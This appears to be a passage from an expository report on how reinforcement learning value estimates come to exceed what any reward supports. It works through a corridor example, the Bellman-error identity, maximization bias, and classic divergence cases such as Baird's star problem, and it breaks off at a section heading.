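# Learned values that no reward supports: overestimation and self-reinforcing targets in reinforcement learning

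## How a learned value is meant to rest on reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many reinforcement learning methods store a value estimate for each situation or action, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow. Waiting for the whole outcome before correcting an estimate would be slow, so these methods correct each estimate using other estimates the agent has learned. This often works well, but it lets an error in one estimate spread to others, and under some conditions a state or action keeps a high value that no reward ever justified. Researchers have been tracing the causes since 1993. Their findings are easiest to follow after seeing how a learned value rests on reward in the ordinary case.

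### A corridor with one reward

In each state of its environment, the agent picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a next state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. A corridor has five positions. The two ends are terminal states, where the episode stops, and the three states between them are S1, S2 and S3, from top to bottom. The agent can move up or down. Moving from S3 into the bottom end gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

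The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in S1 and walks straight down collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is $0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.81 \cdot 1 = 0.81$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so only the last move has any value.

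A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. For a policy $\pi$, the true value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ these best values are:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
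| S1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| S2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| S3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Going up from S2 is worth 0.73 rather than zero because the agent can turn around in S1 and walk back. Going up from S1 ends the episode with no reward.

The agent does not know this table. It has estimates, written $V$ and $Q$ without a superscript, and this report is about how far they can drift from $V^\pi$, $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate in every state.

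### Learning one estimate from the next

The most direct way to learn a value is to run many episodes to the end, add up the discounted rewards in each, and average the totals. This Monte Carlo method uses only rewards, but it is noisy because each total depends on many chance events, and it cannot update anything until an episode ends.

Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$, the rule is

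$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

The quantity $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Since the target contains an estimate, the field's word for the procedure is bootstrapping. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does the same for actions and puts the largest next estimate into the target:

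$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards this target by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between them. If $s'$ is terminal, no future reward can follow, so the target is $r$ alone. Terminal steps are the only steps where the target contains no estimate.

Murphy follows Q-learning through the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step size of 1 and all estimates starting at 0. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it steps from S3 into the bottom end, and the estimate for "down" in S3 becomes 1. No other estimate changes. In the second episode, the agent passes from S2 to S3, and the estimate for "down" in S2 becomes $0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$. In the third, "down" in S1 becomes $0.9 \cdot 0.9 = 0.81$. Value spreads backwards from the reward, one step per visit, so each of these estimates derives from a reward that the agent received.

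The target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whichever action the agent actually takes. Q-learning can therefore learn about the greedy policy from data that a different policy gathered, such as an exploring agent's experience or an old log. This is called off-policy learning. With a table that holds one entry per state-action pair, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every pair infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

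Tables become impractical when a state is, say, a screen image from a video game. Function approximation instead uses a neural network or other formula to compute all the values from shared parameters, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. The convergence proof for tables no longer applies, and researchers showed in the mid-1990s that estimates can even grow without limit.

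### Unrolling the target

How much of an estimate comes from reward? Take a step size of 1 and a single path of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$. After an update, $V(s_0) = r_0 + \gamma V(s_1)$. But the number stored for $s_1$ came from an earlier update of its own, so it equals $r_1 + \gamma V(s_2)$ with a still older value for $s_2$. Substituting $n$ times gives

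$$V(s_0) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n V_{\text{old}}(s_n).$$

The $n$ discounted rewards are things that happened. The term $\gamma^n V_{\text{old}}(s_n)$ is an old estimate, and reward backs it only so far as reward backed that estimate when the agent stored it. (Some algorithms use this whole expression as their target, under the name n-step return. Here it simply describes what ordinary one-step learning has done. With a step size below 1, an estimate is a weighted average of many such expansions, including some share of its own starting value.)

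In the corridor, the old estimate disappears after three steps because the path from S1 ends in a terminal state, whose value is zero by definition. The 0.81 for "down" in S1 therefore comes entirely from reward. Suppose instead that both estimates for S3 had started at 10, and that the agent had updated S2 and then S1 before ever reaching the bottom. The estimate for "down" in S1 would then be $0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.81 \cdot 10 = 8.1$, and none of it would come from reward.

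If the path doesn't reach a terminal state, only discounting reduces the weight of the old estimate, and it may do so slowly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate keeps 35% of its weight after ten steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, it keeps 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

### The accounting identity

The unrolling shows where an unfounded value can sit. A second piece of algebra gives its exact size. Fix a policy $\pi$ and define the gap at a state and action as the estimate minus what the next step supports:

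$$g(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a')\,],$$

where $\pi$ picks $a'$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The literature's name for this gap is the Bellman error, after the Bellman equation, which the true values satisfy: $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')]$. Write $\Delta = Q - Q^\pi$ for the error of the estimate. Subtracting the Bellman equation from the definition of the gap removes the reward and leaves

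$$\Delta(s,a) = g(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(s',a')].$$

The error here is the gap here plus the discounted error one step later. Applying the same equation to the later error, and going on for $n$ steps, produces $n$ discounted gaps and a remainder $\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s_n,a_n)]$. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the estimates are bounded, the remainder goes to zero, and

$$Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k g(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

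with the sum running along the path that $\pi$ takes from $(s,a)$. An overestimate is therefore the discounted total of the gaps that lie ahead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove the result as a theorem, and *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) contains a matrix version with the remark that the fact is well known but seldom stated clearly.

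If $\gamma < 1$ and the gap is zero everywhere the policy goes, the learned value is not an overestimate. Lasting overestimation therefore requires a positive gap somewhere along the policy's path that training fails to remove. For the greedy policy, $Q(s',a')$ is the maximum in the Q-learning target, so the gap is the average correction that Q-learning would still make. A maximum over noisy estimates can keep creating new gaps, updates to shared parameters can undo the correction, and the data may lack the transition that would reveal the gap.

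The condition must hold "everywhere the policy goes" because an estimate can be wrong even when the gap is zero on every recorded step. Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example in which all rewards are zero and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. Suppose the first estimate is any number $C$ and the second is $C/\gamma$. The gap on the recorded step is $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$, but the true value is zero, so the first estimate is wrong by $C$.

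A small gap is also not good evidence of a small error, even with complete data. If every estimate is 1 above the true value, the gap at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, because the errors on the two sides of the equation nearly cancel. If the estimates are instead 1 too high or too low at random, the average absolute gap is 1. Conversely, a constant gap of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ means an error of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. So inflating all values uniformly, the error one would most want to catch, has the smallest effect on the gap, which is the quantity that training can observe. Fujimoto and colleagues found a mismatch between gap and error in experiments on standard benchmarks. They trained value functions on a million transitions gathered by the policy under evaluation. The method that minimised the gap directly reached the smallest gaps but had larger value errors than an iterative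 method that took its targets from a fixed copy of the estimates.

### A loop that pays nothing

The simplest case of a value without reward is a single state with one action, which leads back to the same state and gives a reward of 0. The true value is 0. If the estimate $V$ starts at 10 and the step size is 1, each update replaces $V$ with $0 + \gamma V$.

| Discount factor | First values | Gap at the start | Updates to fall to 1% |
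|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10, 9.9, 9.80 | 0.1 | 459 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | never |

The identity checks out in the first two rows. A gap of 1 at every future step, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 10, and so does a gap of 0.1 discounted at 0.99. Nothing in the loop corrects the estimate except the discount factor, which removes 10% or 1% of it at each update. (In a table, the same factor limits the worst error over all states when an algorithm updates every state from a known model: each sweep multiplies it by $\gamma$ or less.)

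A smaller step size slows the decay. Each update multiplies the estimate by $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimate takes about 4,600 updates to fall to 1% of its starting value. The schedule of step sizes can matter far more. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that when the step size at update $t$ is $1/t$, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas step sizes of $1/t^{\omega}$, with $\omega$ between one half and 1, keep the growth polynomial. In the loop, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and step sizes of $1/t$, the estimate shrinks roughly like $t^{-0.1}$ and needs more than $10^{19}$ updates to reach 1% of its starting value. With $\omega = 0.6$ it needs about 1,600. Both schedules satisfy the convergence theorem, but with step sizes of $1/t$ the value is permanent in practice.

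At $\gamma = 1$ the value never decays. The Bellman equation for the loop is $V = V$, and every real number solves it. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) uses this example to mark the boundary of the discounted theory. The identity fails here because its remainder, $\gamma^n \Delta$, never shrinks. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) gives a case, stated in costs, in which the agent can circle for free or leave at a cost $b$. The equation is $J = \min(b, J)$. An estimate that starts between 0 and $b$ stays where it is, which is pessimistic because the true minimum is 0. An estimate that starts below 0 also stays there, but it predicts a gain that the agent will never receive.

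Undiscounted problems arise in software and hardware verification, where engineers compute the probability that a system ever reaches some target state. Discounting would make that probability wrong. A natural way to bound it from above is to start every estimate at 1 and update downwards. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) describes how two states that lead to each other can keep each other's estimates at 1 forever, although neither can achieve that value. The remedy, called deflating, lowers the estimates inside a loop to the best value the agent could get by leaving it. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) traces the failure to these loops, which cause it even in problems with a single decision-maker, and extends deflating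 to games in which two players move at once. Finding the loops requires knowing the possible transitions between states, which an agent learning from samples usually doesn't know.

Dropping the discount does no harm if the policy is certain to reach a terminal state, because the remainder in the identity still goes to zero. But that condition can easily fail, as the corridor shows. At $\gamma = 1$, going up and going down from S2 are both worth 1, because a detour doesn't reduce the return. A greedy agent that breaks the tie in favour of "up" goes to S1, returns to S2 and repeats this loop forever. It never collects any reward, even though its estimates satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

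### Starting too high on purpose

Programmers sometimes start all of an agent's value estimates well above any plausible return. With these optimistic initial values, a greedy agent tries an action, gets less than it estimated, lowers that estimate and switches to another action whose estimate is still higher. The agent therefore explores without making any random moves. On ten-armed bandits, which are one-step problems with ten actions, a greedy agent whose estimates start at 5 when the true values are around 0 does worse at first than an agent that starts at 0 and explores at random a tenth of the time, but it does better later.

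In longer problems, a visit lowers an estimate only as far as its target, which may itself contain another inflated estimate. Suppose all six corridor estimates start at 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 1. The first move from S3 into the bottom end sets "down" in S3 to its true value of 1, because that target contains no estimate. But "up" in S3 is still 10, so the next time the agent reaches S3, it turns back from the reward. It keeps circling among the middle states, and each update sets an estimate to 0.9 times another inflated one. It takes 22 such multiplications to bring the original 10 below 1, so that the agent prefers the real reward.

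Once the estimate for "up" in S3 has fallen below 1, the greedy agent never chooses that action again. The estimate stays somewhere between the true value of 0.81 and 1, which is too high but harmless. An action that the agent has never tried keeps its full starting value. This seldom lasts when the agent is free to act on its estimates, because a high estimate leads it to try the action and correct the value. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data cannot make this correction, because it cannot try the action.

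### Two yardsticks for a value that is too high

A learned value can be too high for what the agent now does or for anything it could do. Overestimation is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true return of the policy it should describe. For Q-learning, *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines that policy as the greedy policy with respect to the current estimates. Unsupported value, or phantom value, is the amount by which an estimate exceeds $Q^*$, the best expected return that any policy could obtain.

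Overestimation and unsupported value differ in the corridor, again at $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose that halfway through training the estimates in S3 are 0.6 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and those in S2 are 0.3 for "up" and 0.4 for "down". The greedy policy goes up from S3 and down from S2 forever, so its return is 0 and the estimate of 0.6 is too high by 0.6. None of that 0.6 is unsupported, because an agent that went up from S3 could still turn round and earn 0.81. If the estimate were 2, the overestimation would be 2, of which 1.19 would be unsupported.

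No policy beats the best one, so unsupported value can never exceed overestimation. If the gap is zero along the greedy policy's path and $\gamma$ is below 1, neither can occur. The two are equal when the greedy policy is already optimal, and also wherever all rewards are zero, because every policy then earns 0. With a simulator, one can estimate overestimation by running the current policy many times and averaging its returns. Measuring unsupported value requires knowing the best possible return, which nobody knows for most problems of interest. The zero-reward examples are useful because the best possible return in them is known to be 0, so any positive estimate is entirely unsupported.

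## 1993: How taking a maximum over noisy estimates inflates values

Q-learning's target includes the largest value estimate for the next state, and during learning every estimate contains some error. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that taking the maximum of these estimates pushes values upwards even when the errors average zero. They had been combining Q-learning with neural networks and other approximators, on problems from robot control to chess, and had run into failures they couldn't explain.

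### Why the largest estimate is too high on average

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a true value of 0, and its estimate of each value is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the maximum of the two is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. The rest of the time it is +1, so the maximum averages $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, although the largest true value is 0.

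The general argument is nearly as short. Call the estimates $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as any particular one, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[X_a]$ for every action $a$. This includes the action with the highest average, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

The difference between the two sides is the maximization bias. The argument holds whatever the shape of the errors, and whether or not they are independent. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proved that for estimates that are right on average, the two sides are equal only if every truly best option is certain to have the top estimate, so any chance that noise lifts a worse option above the best one creates a bias.

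Several fields discovered this effect independently. Thaler (1988) traces the "winner's curse" in auctions to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. When many bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Thaler recommends auctioning a jar of coins to a class, where the average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

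Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same problem for anyone who ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one. The chosen project will disappoint on average, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice. With three options all worth 0 and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the options separate, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures of 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart. (Disappointment is the estimate minus the true value of the option chosen, so it corresponds to overestimation. The maximization bias compares the estimate with the best option available.)

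### The bias in one target

Thrun and Schwartz modelled each stored value in the next state $s'$ as a correct value plus an error $Y_a$ that comes from the function approximator. They took the errors to be independent and uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $e$. The reward is the same with or without the errors, so it cancels, and the error in the target is

$$Z = \gamma\,\big[\max_a\big(Q_{\text{correct}}(s',a) + Y_a\big) - \max_a Q_{\text{correct}}(s',a)\big].$$

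If all $n$ actions in $s'$ are equally good, their common value cancels too, and $Z = \gamma \max_a Y_a$. To find the average, rescale each error to $U_a = (Y_a + e)/2e$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all $n$ of these lie below $u$ is $u^n$, so the largest has density $n u^{n-1}$ and average

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Undoing the rescaling gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Y_a\big] = 2e\,\frac{n}{n+1} - e = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1} = c,$$

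and each target is too high by $\gamma c$ on average. With $e = 1$, $c$ is 0 for a single action, 1/3 for two, 2/3 for five and 0.82 for ten. It can't exceed $e$, because no single error does.

That ceiling comes from the uniform distribution. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, *QSIM* (2026) derives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which keeps growing with the number of actions $n$. The paper concerns teams of agents, where each combination of the agents' actions has its own value. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, so the bound is about $4.8\sigma$.

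The average excess is largest when the actions are equally good. With two actions and $e = 1$, if one action is better by $d$ (between 0 and 2), the average excess is $(2-d)^3/24$. This is 1/3 when the actions are equal, 1/24 when they differ by 1, and 0 when they differ by 2, because the ranges of the two estimates no longer overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected the excess to be near the upper end of this range in navigation, because many small movements lead to places of almost equal merit, and near zero in game playing, because a position often has few good moves.

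The independence assumption also matters. If all the errors in a state rose and fell together, the maximum would shift by their common error, which averages zero, so there would be no bias. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that approximation errors are generally not independent and that the effect is hard to quantify. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, call the assumption "rather special" and leave approximation error out of their analysis. So the formula for $c$ shows how the bias arises but doesn't predict its size in a particular network.

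### A value of 66 when every reward is zero

An excess of 0.6 in one target might seem tolerable. But the update stores the inflated number, and other targets then include it.

Take an environment in which every reward is 0 and every state offers five actions. All of them are equally good, since nothing ever pays. Let $e = 1$, so that $c = 2/3$, and let fresh errors enter each time the algorithm computes a target. To keep random fluctuation out of the arithmetic, suppose that each update moves every estimate to its average target. At $\gamma = 0.9$, estimates that start at 0 move to $0.9 \cdot (0 + 2/3) = 0.6$, then to $0.9 \cdot (0.6 + 2/3) = 1.14$, then to 1.63. They stop rising at the value $q$ that an update leaves unchanged:

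$$q = \gamma(q + c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | After 1 update | After 10 | After 100 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 6.3 | 41.8 | 66 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 6.6 | 63.4 | 666 |

All of the final value is unsupported. The size of the noise is the same in all three rows.

The accounting identity gives the same totals. When every stored estimate equals $q$, the gap at each step is $q - \gamma q$, which is 0.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.66 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The discounted sum of these gaps over all future steps is $0.6/0.1 = 6$ in the first case and $0.66/0.01 = 66$ in the second. In the single-state loop with no reward, discounting gradually removed an inflated starting value, but here the maximum over fresh errors adds back what discounting removes, which is 0.6 per update once the estimate reaches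 6 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Overestimation caused by the maximum differs from optimistic initial values, which fall as the agent gains experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) points out that these overestimates appear only after updating, and calls them "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". More visits to a state don't help if each visit brings new noise.

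Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, reproduced the effect in a very small environment with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a table of values. They added fresh Gaussian noise to the next-state value estimates each time they computed a target. The learned values settled above the true optimum when the target used the maximum of these estimates. Noise made little difference to the values learned from an average over the policy's own actions, because the average of zero-mean errors also has mean zero.

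If the noise fades, so does the bias. In a table, the noise comes from random rewards and transitions, and more samples average it away. Döring and colleagues studied a case where the agent chooses among $k$ actions whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $N$ samples of each action, the bias one step earlier is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

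With five actions, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this lower bound is about 0.08 after a hundred samples of each action, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Overestimation in a table can therefore last a long time, but it is temporary under the conditions of the convergence theorem. A function approximator with limited capacity may never eliminate its errors, which is why Thrun and Schwartz concentrated on approximation.

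Errors below the true value don't accumulate in the same way. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and only one estimate is wrong. If it is 1 too high, the target for the preceding state is too high by $\gamma$. If it is 1 too low, the maximum is still 0 and the target is correct. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate upper bounds on positive and negative errors in tabular Q-learning, and the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly. These bounds don't prove that positive errors last longer in every run, but Lee also constructed examples in which they do.

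Under the formula, overestimation grows sharply as the discount factor approaches 1. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) reports an effect in the same direction. The experiment trained a neural network on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the best possible return from the start is about 181, and the learned value exceeded it by 1,459. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the best return is about 34 and the excess was 3.5, with no loss of performance. For constant noise, $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ would shrink by a factor of about 31 between these settings, but the measured excess shrank by a factor of about 420. Either the errors were larger at the higher discount factor, or something besides the maximization bias contributed.

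### When inflated values spoil the policy

Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the greedy policy would not change if every estimate were too high by the same amount. In the zero-reward environment, the values of all actions rise together and the agent loses nothing. Adding a goal makes the errors uneven, because the target for the final step includes no estimated value that the maximum could inflate.

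Thrun and Schwartz analysed deterministic environments where entering a goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. On the best path to the goal, values should rise with each step. If an earlier step has a higher value than a later one, the agent will generally fail to choose well. They asked when the bias reverses this order.

Theorem 1 covers the case in which every target on the path is too high by the full $\gamma c$. Entering the goal is still worth exactly 1, and the step before it gets the value $\gamma(1 + c)$. The order reverses if this exceeds 1, or equivalently if

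$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

The condition can be rearranged as $\gamma c/(1-\gamma) > 1$, where the left side is the final value from the zero-reward environment. So learning should fail once noise alone can sustain a value larger than the reward at the goal. An agent next to the goal would then estimate a higher value for some detour than for finishing. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, $c$ is 0.067 and the threshold is $\gamma = 0.9375$.

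Theorems 2 and 3 start from what sounds like a better situation. All values along a path of length $L$ are already correct except the first, which the agent is about to update. Its correct value is $\gamma^L$, and the next value on the path is $\gamma^{L-1}$. The order survives an overestimate of $\gamma c$ only if

$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L \ge \gamma c.$$

With a discount factor near 1, neighbouring values are almost equal and a small error reverses them. With a low discount factor, both values are close to zero when the goal is far away, and the difference is again small. The most favourable choice is $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$. Theorem 2 inserts it and finds that learning should fail at every discount factor if

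$$e > \frac{n+1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{(L-2)^{L-2}}{(L-1)^{L-1}}.$$

For five actions, a path of length 60 and correct values between 0 and 1, the limit on $e$ is 0.0094. Theorem 3 uses the same inequality to limit the discount factor $\gamma$ for a given error. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, a path of length 7 requires a $\gamma$ between 0.818 and 0.848, and no $\gamma$ works for length 8.

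Correct values further along the path make the problem worse. If the next value is inflated too, the two errors partly cancel in the comparison, which is why the threshold in Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the length of the path.

The theorems describe averages in deliberately bad cases, so a particular run may succeed where they predict failure. They also use the full $c$, which requires the actions to be equally good, but on the best path one action has to be better than the rest. In navigation the difference can be small. At $\gamma = 0.98$, taking two extra steps to reach the goal lowers the value by only 4%.

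### The simulated robot

Thrun and Schwartz tested the predictions on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors measured the distance and direction to both. It had five actions and received +1 for entering the goal region and −1 for a collision. A separate approximator estimated each action's values, and the robot replayed old experience to learn more from it.

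They tuned six approximators individually and compared them. One was an instance-based method, which stored examples and fitted local polynomials to them. The others were neural networks with different kinds of units.

| Approximator | Result |
|---|---|
| Instance-based, local polynomials | Best |
| Network with sigmoidal units | Close behind |
| Radial basis hidden units, sigmoidal outputs | Close behind |
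| Radial basis hidden units, linear outputs | Mediocre, and only in a small range of discount factors |
| Network with sinusoidal units | No better than random |
| Network with radial basis units | No better than random |

For the instance-based learner, Thrun and Schwartz varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.98 and measured how often the robot reached the goal from twenty test positions, averaging over eight runs. At 0.98, learning failed completely. By Theorem 1, errors of about 0.03 would be enough to cause this failure with five actions.

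In the network with linear outputs, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, even though no return could be larger than 1. Thrun and Schwartz attributed this to overestimation. A network with the same type of hidden units but sigmoidal outputs gave much better results, perhaps because sigmoidal outputs have a fixed upper limit, which may have prevented the worst inflation. Linear outputs have no such limit.

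The robot experiment supports an upper limit on useful discount factors, but it is weaker evidence that the maximum causes that limit. Thrun and Schwartz didn't run a version with the maximum removed from the target. Updates to shared parameters can also make values grow, even without a maximum, and the experiment can't distinguish the two effects.

### The remedies they proposed

Thrun and Schwartz suggested five ways to reduce the damage but did not test them against one another. The first was to prefer approximators with unbounded memory, such as the instance-based learner, whose errors may approach zero as examples accumulate. The second was to use the existing TD(λ) family of methods to put more observed rewards into the target, so that biased estimates carry less weight.

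They also proposed replacing discounting with a fixed penalty for every step. Neighbouring values on the path would then differ by the same amount at any distance from the goal, which would make long paths less fragile. But the bias would remain. In a loop without discounting, each update subtracts the penalty and adds a bias of up to $c$, so if the penalty is smaller than the bias, the estimate grows without limit.

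A related proposal was to estimate the upward bias and subtract it as a "pseudo-cost". That requires knowing both the environment and the approximator well. The bias ranges from 0 to $\gamma c$ depending on how close the actions' values are, so a single deduction would be too large in some states and too small in others.

The last proposal was to make the approximator tend to underestimate, particularly where data are sparse. An instance-based learner could predict low values far from its stored examples, and a neural network could train on invented examples with low targets. This reduces inflation but introduces some underestimation, a tradeoff that researchers returned to from 2018 with clipped targets. All five proposals use the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it, whereas double estimators, introduced in 2010, use separate estimates for the two steps.

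## 1995 to 1997: Values that grow when every reward is zero

Between 1995 and 1997, researchers published small examples that isolate the effect of shared parameters, which the robot experiment could not separate from the effect of the maximum. The agent in these examples has no choice of action, so the target contains no maximum. The values can grow without limit even though the updates contain no noise and every reward is zero.

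### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, described an environment with two states. The first always leads to the second, and the second always leads back to itself. Both true values are 0. The function approximator has one adjustable weight, $w$. It estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, so $w = 0$ makes both estimates exactly right.

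The simplest way to make the values grow is to train only on the step from the first state to the second, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain. The estimate is $w$ and the target is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate towards the target by changing the weight:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

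If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, each update moves a nonzero weight further from zero. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. A weight that starts at 1 reaches 2.16 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred.

The update changes $w$ to bring the estimate closer to its target. But raising $w$ by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 1.8, so the difference between them grows with each update.

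The accounting identity shows which state the unsupported value comes from. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is $w - 1.8w = -0.8w$ in the first state and $2w - 1.8w = 0.2w$ in the second, where it recurs at every later step. Discounted to the first state, the later gaps add up to $1.8w$, so the total is $-0.8w + 1.8w = w$, the whole estimate for the first state. When $w$ is positive, the only positive gap is in the second state, where the algorithm never trains.

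If $w$ starts below zero, both values fall without limit. The feedback therefore amplifies errors of either sign, whereas the maximization bias pushes values upwards. In an agent with both problems, maximization could create a small positive error that the feedback would then enlarge.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original procedure trained both states equally. In each round, it computed both targets from the current weight $w$ and then chose the new weight $w'$ that fitted them best, by minimising

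$$(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w' = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma w$, so the weight grows if $\gamma$ is above 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the growth factor is again 1.08, but now per round. The weight can therefore grow even with the best available fit in every round and an approximator that can represent the true values perfectly.

### Baird's star problem

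A year earlier, Baird (1995) published a larger example in *Residual Algorithms*. It has six states arranged like a star. Each of the five outer states leads to the central state, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, and the algorithm trains on each of the six transitions equally often.

The approximator has seven weights. Each state has a weight of its own, and all six states share the weight $w_0$:

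$$V(s_i) = w_0 + 2w_i \quad (i = 1, \dots, 5), \qquad V(s_6) = 2w_0 + w_6.$$

The approximator has seven weights for six states, so it can represent any set of values, including the correct one, in which every value is zero. Limited capacity therefore does not explain why the values grow.

If every weight starts at 1 except $w_6$, which starts at 10, the outer values start at 3 and the central value starts at 12. With $\gamma = 0.999$, all six states have the same target, $0.999 \cdot 12 = 11.988$.

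Each outer value is 8.988 below its target, so training on an outer state raises the shared weight $w_0$. The central value is 0.012 above its target, so training on the central state lowers $w_0$. One sweep over the six transitions raises $w_0$ five times and lowers it once. Before scaling by the step size, the increases total $5 \cdot 8.988 = 44.94$ and the decrease is $2 \cdot 0.012 = 0.024$, where the factor of 2 comes from the $2w_0$ in the central value. With a step size of 0.01, $w_0$ rises by about 0.45. The central value therefore rises by about 0.90, and every target rises with it.

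| Sweeps | Outer values | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 12.90 |
| 100 | 139 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 1.3 million |

Only training on the central state pulls the shared weight down, and the error there is $1-\gamma$ times the state's value, so a lower discount factor makes this correction stronger. With small step sizes, the values return to zero if $\gamma$ is below 14/15, or about 0.933. Slightly above that threshold, they swing between positive and negative with growing size, and at 0.999 they rise without oscillating.

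### Removing one ingredient at a time

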